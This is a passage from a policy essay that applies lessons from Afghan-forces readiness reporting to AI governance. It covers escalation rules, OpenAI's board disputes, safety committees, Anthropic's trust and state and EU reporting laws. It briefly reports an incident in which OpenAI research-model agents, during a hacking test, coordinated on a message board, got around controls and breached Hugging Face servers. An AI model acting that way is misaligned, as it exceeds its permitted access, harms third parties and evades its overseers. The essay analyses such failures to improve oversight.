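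The timing also made the model easier to give up. Regulators and journalists were watching OpenAI closely after the summer's incidents, so releasing a dishonest model would have been unusually embarrassing, and the company expected its next models to be more capable. The decision shows that bad news could reach OpenAI's leaders and change their minds under those conditions. It doesn't show how often they hear such news and release the model anyway, because overruled objections, unlike cancelled launches, usually go unreported.

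### An escalation rule

The rule below combines OpenAI's 30-minute limit with steps that would have dealt with the failures of May to July. The later time limits are a proposal, and they can be longer than the first because a paused test does less damage while people think.

| Time after the warning | Who must know | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | The on-call responder and the person running the test | Pause the test unless they can show that the alarm is false |
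| 4 hours | The heads of security and of alignment | Read the original warning and all earlier ones about the same system |
| 24 hours | The executive who can stop a test or a release | Decide in writing whether the pause continues |

A warning that is not about a running test, such as an employee's doubts about monitoring, can skip the first step. The leaders should receive it in the words of the person who raised it. It can come with a covering note like Rumsfeld's, but the note should not replace the warning.

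Only the heads of security and alignment, acting together, may close a warning, and neither should be responsible for the launch date. They have to give a written reason to the person who raised the warning, who can appeal to the executive. A reply also encourages people to raise other warnings, because it shows that somebody considered this one.

The executive can overrule the two heads and restart the test, but cannot close the warning. The record should then say "risk accepted", with the executive's name and the date, and the warning should stay on the open list. Otherwise a later reader may mistake an overruled warning for a resolved one.

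The rule will cause many unnecessary pauses. If a pause delays testing by half a day and a breach delays it by 30 days, pausing is worthwhile as long as more than one warning in 60 would otherwise lead to a breach. But responders who see 59 false alarms for every real one will start dismissing alarms too quickly. Each week, someone outside the on-call team should recheck a random sample of the alarms they dismissed.

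Under this rule, the team that saw the agents' messages in late May would have had to tell the heads of security and alignment the same day. The test would have stopped on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed the alarm. Nobody could have restarted the tests on 7 July until both heads had read the two earlier warnings and the report on the failed server, or an executive had signed to accept the risk.

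## Informing the board

A warning that reaches the chief executive can stop there, because a board hears about safety mainly from the executives it oversees. Directors are usually part-time and meet for a few hours at a time. They read papers that executives wrote or approved, and rarely talk to the people who ran the tests. If a test result of "3 of 20 attempts" has become "no reliable capability" by the time the papers go out, the directors have no way to notice.

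Presidents who doubted the Afghan ratings could compare them with bleaker intelligence assessments, but a board has no second source of information unless it arranges one.

### What OpenAI's board heard in 2022 and 2023

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the business, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

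Helen Toner, one of those who left, said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so directors could not tell how well the processes worked or what needed to change. She also said the board learned on Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT. According to Toner, Altman could always offer an innocent explanation for any single case, but after years of this the four directors who fired him had stopped believing what he told them.

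OpenAI's executives may honestly have thought there was nothing to report about ChatGPT. People at the company saw it as a low-key research preview, and developers had been able to use the underlying model since March 2022. But this meant that what the board knew depended on the executives' guess about what would matter, and the guess was badly wrong. A rule that the board hears of every public release in advance would have required only one email from them.

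The reports about GPT-4 are more serious. According to Keach Hagey in The Wall Street Journal in 2025, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to the model. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not mention this in a six-hour board meeting. One director heard about it from an employee in the hallway on the way out.

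The India release came up again in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports the testimony of Rosie Campbell, a former employee. She said the model itself posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed safety processes that people would reliably follow as the technology became more powerful. A director who wrongly believed that every release went through the panel would have kept relying on the panel for more dangerous models.

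Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar problem one level below the board. She testified that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the panel's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Her testimony carries extra weight because she had backed Altman's return in 2023, fearing the company would collapse without it. Tasha McCauley, another director who left, testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, as Piedmont Exedra reported. When Musk's lawyer said business associates had called Altman deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

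Toner's request for proof is a method any director can copy. With three assurances of which two were false, checking just one at random would have exposed the problem two times out of three. Board papers usually contain more assurances and, one hopes, fewer false ones. If 2 of 20 are false and a director asks for the original records behind 5 of them, the chance of finding at least one false assurance is

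1 − (15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19) ≈ 0.45,

or 45%. If the directors do this at four meetings with the same error rate, it rises to 91%. Executives who expect the check also have a reason to look at the records before they make the claim.

### The company's reply

In The Economist in May 2024, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the firing, rejected the claims of former directors Toner and McCauley. They wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. They also pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents.

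OpenAI had published a summary of that review in March 2024. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the previous board had broken down. It concluded that the board had not fired him over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. It also concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

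These conclusions are easier to reconcile with Toner's account than they seemed during the public argument. WilmerHale explained why the board acted, but OpenAI's summary contains no finding on whether Altman's statements about safety reviews were accurate. Directors can lose faith in what they are told without believing that any particular product is dangerous, and directors with bad information would struggle to tell whether one was.

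Taylor and Summers's good experience of Altman is weak evidence, since a director cannot notice what an executive leaves out. The review is better evidence, because the lawyers could read the company's documents. But it produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation into OpenAI, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers dealt with the GPT-4 approvals, and new directors have no report to read. Of the specific complaints, the one about the approvals seems the best supported, because Toner compared what Altman had said with the panel's decisions. The complaint about ChatGPT shows a gap in reporting, but hardly deception.

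### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee's first four members included Altman, the chief executive. He therefore helped oversee his own company's safety decisions. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that summer. In September he became chair and Altman left the committee. OpenAI announced at the same time that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

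In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions, some of which secured the committee's powers. Another requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups, has tracked how far OpenAI complies. The table shows what the campaign found in September 2026, plus a later appointment.

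| Condition | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release | It has formally requested two delays |
| The committee has a contractual right of approval over the company's safety and security actions | OpenAI has not published the contract or defined which actions it covers |
| The chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but can observe the company's board meetings | Kolter holds the post |
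| The company gives the nonprofit staff and resources at no cost | No staff are known to work on oversight |
| By late October 2026, a second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | Paul Christiano joined in September |

Kolter said at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said that on many other occasions its requests for information or more data before its final review had also caused a delay, and that nobody had pushed back.

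The committee's power to request data may be more useful than its power to ask for a formal delay. It needs a reason to think the release is unsafe before it asks for a delay, and part-time directors may not have one, but they can request data as soon as they notice that something is missing. A company that is waiting to launch also has a strong incentive to answer quickly. Toner's board could ask questions too, but the company could launch before answering them.

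Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee can slow OpenAI down, but it is not enough to judge how strict the committee is. Two formal delays in 5 reviews would suggest a strict committee and two in 50 a lenient one, but the number of reviews is not public. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed which models were delayed, why, or for how long.

### What the critics say is missing

Not For Private Gain's main concern is the committee's capacity. Every member is part-time. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the hires it has announced are for grantmaking and general operations. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." He was answering a question about safety research, which the nonprofit doesn't need to do, but overseeing safety also takes work.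 Without staff, the committee has to ask the company to check the company's own figures.

In September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board. By the campaign's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. At least three of them run businesses that are large OpenAI customers. Shared directors know more about what the company is planning, but they have to weigh revenue when they meet as the company's board and ignore it when they meet as the nonprofit's.

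The campaign could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation that followed. The committee probably did not know about the agents' message board, since even the leaders of OpenAI's incident response were unaware of it in early July.

Fixing that would have required better reporting inside the company, and perhaps more. The delays Kolter described all concerned releases, which come to the committee for a final review, but the breach came from an internal test, which did not need one. The committee's remit also covers model development, so it could ask for a monthly list of every incident in testing, including those that staff consider closed.

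### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano's arrival on 9 September 2026 addressed some of this criticism. According to the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, he joined its board and the committee but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. That appears to satisfy the condition about a second separate director. If nobody else has joined or left, nine of eleven directors still sit on both boards.

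He also brings expertise that few directors have. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and worked on evaluating advanced models for the US government. A director with that background can read the evaluators' raw results without waiting for an executive to explain them. One drawback is that, in his government role, he has to stay out of all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

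Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behavior and results they can verify. That is sensible advice for judging his own appointment too. An expert can help the committee ask better questions, but he is only one part-time director, and there is no public record yet of what he has asked.

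### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body above Anthropic's board, can appoint a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees hold no shares in Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had become a trustee. The astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the company's planned stock market listing would put more pressure on this unusual structure. Trustees can still have ties to the company without owning shares. Tino Cuéllar, for example, became a trustee in January 2026 and later stepped down to join Anthropic.

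Since 29 April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of all or part of a risk report, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). This is the Trust's most relevant power here. The Trust must also approve the reviewers. Without such a request, Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. GovAI calls the "highly capable" condition a very high bar.

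The Trust had not used its power to request a review when Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thought the Trust should at least do so next time. No request had become public by early December, but the policy also allows private reviews, so the Trust could have requested one without announcing it.

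METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published reviews of two sections of the August report that autumn, but there is no sign that the Trust asked for them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) traces METR's new, employee-like access to a commitment the company made in September. The trustees may have seen no need to request what Anthropic was already arranging. Still, who requests a review matters because it affects how freely the reviewers can publish. Anthropic could have vetoed the first of METR's reviews, although it did not remove anything. Under the policy's formal procedure, which would apply to a request from the Trust, reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like.

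One weakness of the formal procedure is that outside review comes after the executives' decision. Under Anthropic's policy of July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, first approve a risk report. They then send it to the board and the Trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. An external reviewer can receive the report up to a week later and has 30 days to comment. The Trust could therefore still be waiting for outside advice 37 days after learning of the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust see the report.

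As an exception, both the board and the Trust must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. Requiring both approvals is sensible here because executives in a race will find "others are doing it anyway" especially persuasive.

### A one-page safety report

A board could ask for the page below before every major release. The evaluators should write it, and the executives can attach a reply. The model and figures in this example are invented.

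| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Approve the release on 12 March, delay it, or ask for more data |
| Results against thresholds fixed in advance | Hacking test: 3 successes in 20 attempts. The threshold, fixed on 10 January before testing began, is 5. Last year's threshold was 3, which the model would have reached. |
| Tests not done | We had 2 days to prepare instead of the planned 10. We did not test the model with outside hacking tools or check the safeguards on contractors' accounts. |
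| Dissent, in the dissenter's words | "With another week I would expect at least 5 successes. I would wait." (Lead evaluator) |
| Changes since the first draft | The safety group asked us to replace "we ran out of time" with "testing was time-limited." We kept the number of days. |
| Private session | 30 minutes with the lead evaluator and one tester, before the vote and without executives |

If the model's true success rate were 25%, the rate the threshold stands for, it would still score 3 or lower in about 23% of such tests. A director who saw only "3 against a threshold of 5" on this page might feel safe without realizing this. Together, the chance of such a low score, the short preparation and the lead evaluator's objection are a good reason to ask for more data.

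Nobody appears to have tested a page like this on a real board, so the evidence concerns its parts. The evidence is strongest for including the results and the missing tests. The shifting Afghan grades are one example, and Anthropic provides a recent one. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report concluded that Anthropic's models might give significant help to such attackers but did not meet the new threshold. A director who saw only the new wording would learn that the models were below the current threshold, but not that they may have crossed the old one.

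The police districts are one reason to give the board a list of missing tests, and Anthropic's contractor platforms are another. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reports. Anthropic later searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. But its February risk report had not considered these platforms, and the company has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low.

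A section headed "tests not done" would have missed this, because nobody had thought of the test. The evaluators should therefore start by listing every place where people or other programs can use the model, and mark each one as checked or unchecked.

There is evidence that companies can report dissent, but not that it changes decisions. Under its policy, Anthropic already sends internal feedback to the board and the Trust with the risk report. The August report also includes a review of its misalignment section by one of Anthropic's own Claude models, which had access to internal messages and documents. The model found one passage "more reassuring than the full record supports" and disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them without reworking the section. As happened with Eikenberry's cables, a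 leader can read a clear objection and still overrule it.

Listing the changes between drafts is only a proposal. It should discourage softened wording, since anyone who softens a draft would know that directors will see the change. But people could agree on the softer words before anyone writes a draft. Directors could reduce this by occasionally asking for the test logs instead.

The private session has indirect support. OpenAI's directors spent six hours with the executives, then learned of the India release from an employee in a hallway. A scheduled conversation would have been more dependable. In the waiting-room experiment of 1972, people passed on bad news more readily to someone it would not hurt, and a director usually has less at stake in a launch date than the chief executive. There is also a precedent in accounting, where the New York Stock Exchange requires the audit committees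 of listed companies to meet their auditors separately from management. The directors should choose which evaluators to see, and should hold the session before every vote so that nobody can read a request for one as a sign of trouble.

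## Reporting to legislators, regulators and the public

Legislators, regulators and the public are at the end of the reporting chain, so what they learn depends mostly on what someone is obliged to tell them. An obligation in place from 2008 produced regular reports to Congress on Afghanistan. Those reports could still mislead someone reading quickly, and from 2014 the military withdrew much of the data behind them.

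### What Congress asked for

The 2008 law in which the U.S. Congress required counts of Afghan units by readiness also required the Pentagon to report every 180 days on absenteeism, the effectiveness of officers and how far insurgents had infiltrated the army and police. The Pentagon had to set goals with a timetable. The report had to be unclassified, although it could have a classified annex.

However, Congress did not define "independently", and the section on these reports set no penalty for a misleading one. It also did not require the Pentagon to explain why a figure had disappeared. The preceding section, which created SIGAR, was stricter about omissions, requiring the President to publish a notice identifying any part of a SIGAR report he withheld from the public.

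### How the Pentagon used the ratings

The first reports to Congress were bleak. In June 2008 the Pentagon said that the Taliban had become "a resilient insurgency", and a year later that security was still deteriorating in much of the country. It first reported "modest gains" in November 2010.

In a confident summary in April 2012, the Department of Defense (2012) told Congress that the number of Afghan army battalions with the top rating had risen from 1 to 13 in about six months, and the number of police units from 0 to 39. It added that the forces' performance in the field "continues to exceed expectations." Forty pages later, it attributed the army's rise "in some part" to the lower requirement for personnel and equipment introduced in August 2011. The department thought better performance mattered more, but it did not say how many of the 13 battalions would have met the old requirement.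 Those 13 were 8% of the 156 battalions in its table.

The police figures had a different problem. Between August 2011 and January 2012, the number of police units in the rating system doubled, from 218 to 435. The rise from 0 to 39 therefore compared two different lists, and some or all of the 39 may have been units that nobody had rated before. The department also wrote that the number of unassessed police units had "decreased from 17 percent" to 14%. If both percentages refer to the full lists, the number went up:

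0.17 × 218 ≈ 37 units in August, but 62 units in January.

A patient reader could find all of this in the report, so the legal duty achieved something. The page with the 13 top-rated battalions came close to answering the question in the law, stating that Afghan army units "rarely operate completely independently." But a member of Congress who read only the summary would not have seen that sentence.

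### How the data disappeared

The military withdrew data in four rounds.

| Date | What it withdrew | Its reason | What it restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Counts of units at each grade | A disclosure officer had judged them secret | Nothing |
| January 2015 | Answers to more than 100 of SIGAR's questions | They could help insurgents | Most, within days |
| October 2017 | Casualties, most performance assessments and, for a time, troop numbers | For casualties, a request from the Afghan government | Total troop numbers |
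| October 2018 | District control | "Limited decision-making value" | Nothing |

The Center for Public Integrity (2014) reported that the first round ended nine years in which the public had seen at least part of the ratings. SIGAR's head, John Sopko, accepted that ratings of individual units could help the Taliban, but saw no sign that totals would. A national count would not tell a Taliban commander which battalion was weak enough to attack. The military's case was somewhat stronger than under the CUAT, because it now graded whole brigades, and a count of about two dozen brigades reveals more about each one than a count of several hundred units. But Sopko was asking only for a high-level overview that identified no units, and the American command in Iraq had never classified its ratings of Iraqi forces.

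The timing of the classification looked suspicious because only 2 of 18 regional police components were "fully capable" in training in July 2014, down from 5 in April. Emptywheel's blog post *US Military Suddenly Decides to Classify Its Analysis of Afghan Troop Capability* called the decision a blatant attempt to cover up failure. Sopko declined to speculate when the blogger asked him about the motive. The army's ratings were improving at the time, so the decision also hid some good news.

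In January 2015 the command went much further and classified even the total that the United States had spent on police salaries, according to the Federation of American Scientists. General John Campbell, the commander in Afghanistan, argued that insurgents could use the details to threaten Afghan and American forces, as reported in WGBH's *U.S. Classifies Some Basic Statistics About Afghan Security Forces* (2015). It is hard to see how insurgents could use the police salary total that way. On 30 January SIGAR published a report without the data and protested. On 1 February Campbell gave Sopko binders of declassified answers, but the readiness data stayed classified. The command said that Campbell still thought it important to protect those data, in a statement quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Govt Backtracks on Classifying Afghanistan Data* (2015).

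While preparing to publish the restored figures, SIGAR learned that some of them were wrong. SIGAR (2015) describes how the military discovered an "accounting error" in the size of the Afghan army in September 2014. It sent corrected numbers to the Pentagon for its October report to Congress, but told SIGAR only on 25 February 2015, hours before SIGAR's planned release. Congress therefore had two official figures for August 2014:

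185,539 from SIGAR and 171,601 from the Pentagon, a difference of 13,938.

The error also changed the apparent trend. SIGAR's original figures showed the army shrinking by 8.8% in a single quarter, which would have suggested a sudden crisis, while the corrected figures showed a fall of 8.5% over three quarters. The military had reviewed SIGAR's drafts several times between the error and its correction without mentioning the mistake.

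The Pentagon still had to report under a new law (Department of Defense, 2015), but the public versions became less informative. SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2019) shows that by April 2019 the command was answering all or part of 13 of SIGAR's questions only in classified or otherwise unpublishable form. For public use, it offered the general remark that senior Afghan leaders continued to show progress in management and planning. It did disclose that Afghan casualties that winter were about 31% higher than a year earlier, but without the totals, nobody outside could tell whether the forces could sustain such losses.

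The last measure to disappear was the share of districts under government control. In November 2017 Campbell's successor, General John Nicholson, called control of the population the "most telling" measure of success, according to FDD's Long War Journal (2019). He and the Afghan president aimed to have 80% of Afghans under government control by the end of 2019. But the government's share of districts fell from 72% in November 2015 to 54% in October 2018, according to KUOW's *The U.S. Public Will No Longer Have A Key Data Point*. The command then stopped producing the assessment. In March 2019 it told SIGAR that the assessment had been "of limited decision-making value" to the commander, by then General Austin Miller.

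Miller may really have found it of little use, since the United States was negotiating with the Taliban and no longer expected to win district by district. But Congress was still paying for the war and needed to know how it was going. The command had also dropped a tracker of reforms in the Afghan forces, and both had been among the few measures available (Lead Inspector General, 2019). A military spokesman then said that SIGAR could use an assessment by the intelligence agencies instead. SIGAR replied that nobody had provided or mentioned that assessment before, according to Marine Corps Times' *Classified or nonexistent*.

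### Nearly 300,000 troops

The size of the Afghan forces was one number the public could still see. On 8 July 2021 President Biden said the United States had trained and equipped nearly 300,000 current members of those forces, and compared them with about 75,000 Taliban. Six days later the Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, told reporters the Afghan forces had "numerous advantages", but he would not share any assessment of how they were doing in battle, VOA reported.

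The 300,000 figure came from Afghan records that the US-led command said it could not validate and that payroll and biometric checks had only partly confirmed. It also included the police, who made up 38% of the total in early 2019. If that share had not changed, there were about 186,000 soldiers, and the advantage over the Taliban was about 2.5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Many Afghan police did fight, so the true ratio was between the two.

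Even an exact count would not have shown how many units could fight without foreign help, which is what Congress had asked in 2008. Outsiders had better evidence. The Long War Journal, which kept its own count of districts, estimated that the number under Taliban control had risen from 73 to 204 since the start of May. The Afghan forces collapsed a month after that estimate.

### What AI companies must report

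Three laws require AI companies to report on their most advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, spells out what the EU duties involve and sets deadlines for them.

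| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, also above $500 million | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Regular reports | A published safety framework; a public report with each new model | A published safety framework | A framework and a report on each model |
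| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Who receives incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

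For a large company, the EU's maximum fine is much larger than California's. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about 26 minutes of that company's revenue. The state's attorney general could seek penalties for several violations, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but the fine alone would not deter a company from hiding a problem that might delay a release.

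The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. SB 53 covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

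The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so only the last category could apply. OpenAI's agents got around its controls during a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking, not escape. Lawyers could disagree about whether the agents deceived the company and how much the catastrophic risk had risen.

If OpenAI had treated the message board that its responders found on 27 June as a reportable incident, California's deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have fallen on 30 June, eleven days before the attack began. Neither deadline helps if the company decides that the event isn't reportable.

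### Models that never go on sale

European law has a larger gap. Its duty to report serious incidents applies once a company places a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. The duty may therefore not cover the unreleased research model that OpenAI mainly blamed for the breach. That model's agents and others ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

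The EU rules may still apply to some internal models. The Act's preamble exempts a model used for purely internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that an attack on another company's servers was not purely internal. But a company has little reason to suggest that interpretation, and the AI Office may not know that the model exists.

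SB 53 goes further by requiring a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months unless it gives the office another reasonable schedule. The public does not see these summaries, and the office depends on the company to have assessed the risks well.

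Where no reporting duty clearly applies, officials can still demand documents afterwards. Fifteen US states told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. These demands may help establish what happened, but they came too late to warn a regulator in June.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

Companies can also promise regulators less than they promise in their own policies. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, while its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, was still in effect. Not For Private Gain compared the two and called the Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework.

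| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the "Critical" level | Stop further development | No such promise |
| Outside testing | Work with third parties on evaluations and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges thresholds and safeguards | An internal Safety Advisory Group | Not assigned to that group |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

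OpenAI says it wrote the second document to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, but that doesn't explain why those promises are missing. The likely reason is legal risk. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own published framework, so breaking a promise the law didn't require could still lead to a fine. A cautious lawyer would leave such promises out even if the company intended to keep them.

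OpenAI has kept at least some of the promises it left out. It paused some training and testing when GPT-6 Astra approached the Critical level in hacking. But it had also promised to add specific safeguards for that level to its Preparedness Framework before any model got there, and it rated Astra Critical without having done so. In August it announced new safeguards and said it would update the framework, which was better than ignoring the gap but came after it had broken the promise.

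The older framework may still have some legal force. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a company that published one policy and secretly followed another could be breaking the law. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company could often use that exemption when its plan had simply changed.

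### Proposals before the US Congress

No comparable federal law is in force for AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to arrange evaluations and block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

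| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval required before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

Requiring a regulator's approval for a launch gives the regulator the same leverage over it that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has, but little over a model that the company never plans to release.

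Evaluators inside OpenAI could have noticed the trouble there in May or June 2026 without waiting for anyone to decide it was a reportable incident. SIGAR, by contrast, mostly sent the military a list of questions each quarter and waited for the answers, which is partly why it took five months to learn of the accounting error.

AI evaluators could acquire a stake in the results, as the Afghan adviser teams did. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company, or who has helped to fix its safeguards, may start to defend the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, normally limits an inspector to seven years at one site. AI evaluators would probably need a shorter limit, perhaps two years, and a ban on joining the company soon afterwards. They should report directly to the regulator, and the company should not see their findings before the regulator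 does.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until mid-2028. Several generations of models could come out before then.

### Countermeasures

The law should specify what a report must contain and when it is due in more detail than Congress did in 2008. If Congress had required the summary to include a table showing the count of top-rated units alongside how many units had been assessed, how many had not, and any change in definitions, the Pentagon could not have left those facts for page 42. An equivalent report on AI would list every model in use, including internal ones, with the tests done and not done on each. The law can also set minimum commitments for a safety framework, so that a company gains nothing by writing a weaker one for regulators.

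The agreements that allowed OpenAI's restructuring require it to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission, and that report also needs such a list. The first is due around late October 2026. Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics for it, including how the company informed the Safety and Security Committee of incidents and how many staff support the committee. It asked for specific numbers so that readers could compare one year with the next.

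Anyone who drops a measure should have to announce it at once, give the last value and explain what will replace it. The US command stopped assessing districts in October 2018 but didn't give SIGAR its reason until March 2019. SB 53 similarly requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That rule does not cover a company that drops an evaluation from its next system card without saying so. A stricter rule would require the company to run the old test alongside the new one for at least two more models. If the reason is secrecy, the notice can still identify the missing measure, as the 2008 law required the President to do for SIGAR's reports.

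Regulators also need the underlying records. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but requires them to describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the report on each model without most such redactions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law that requires companies to publish what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Publishing everything could expose private data or unfixed security holes, so it would be safer to give the full logs to a regulator first. Even with access, people may not check the records. The Pentagon's corrected army figures were in its October 2014 report to Congress, and SIGAR could have compared them with its own figures.

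The last measure is to make a named person liable for false statements. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put the liability on the company, but under US financial law the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify its accounts, and either can face up to ten years in prison for knowingly certifying a false report. An AI company's chief executive could similarly certify its incident reports and test results. The certificate should also state that the executive has read the evaluators' original findings, so that executives can't avoid liability by not asking what the evaluators found.

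Personal liability would deter invented results, but it would have done little to prevent the Pentagon's 2012 summary, because the counts of 13 battalions and 39 police units were true. It might also encourage vaguer reports, since a statement like "leaders continue to demonstrate progress" is almost impossible to prove false. The executive should therefore have to certify the required table as well as anything else the company chooses to report.

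## Checking reports independently

An executive who certifies a false report risks little unless somebody outside the reporting chain can find out. In Afghanistan, SIGAR checked reports from outside the chain for 17 years, long enough to show how much an independent checker can achieve. AI has no equivalent body, but since 2025 a few companies have let outside reviewers read internal reports, and OpenAI has let them come on site to investigate an incident.

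### What made SIGAR independent

Unlike most US inspectors general, who work inside the department they inspect, SIGAR belonged to no department, and no agency head could cancel its audits or investigations. It could also track spending across the Defense Department, the State Department and the aid agency USAID, as SIGAR explains in its final report. It reported to Congress every quarter and published its findings. "We weren't watered down, we weren't toned down," its acting head, Gene Aloise, told reporters in December 2025, according to Defense One's *The $148 billion failure*. Aloise recommended the law that created SIGAR as a model for future watchdogs but doubted that anyone would use it.

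SIGAR also had staff in Afghanistan. For its 2010 audit of the CM ratings, its auditors visited 18 army and police units in three regions. That was how they noticed the shortage of drivers in the police district of Bati Kot. German advisers to an army brigade in Kunduz told SIGAR that the lack of drivers was one of the biggest obstacles to making the brigade effective.

Those 18 units were about 6% of the 280 that headquarters was rating. SIGAR's staff needed military escorts to reach dangerous areas, so the organisation they were checking had some control over where they could go.

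### What SIGAR achieved

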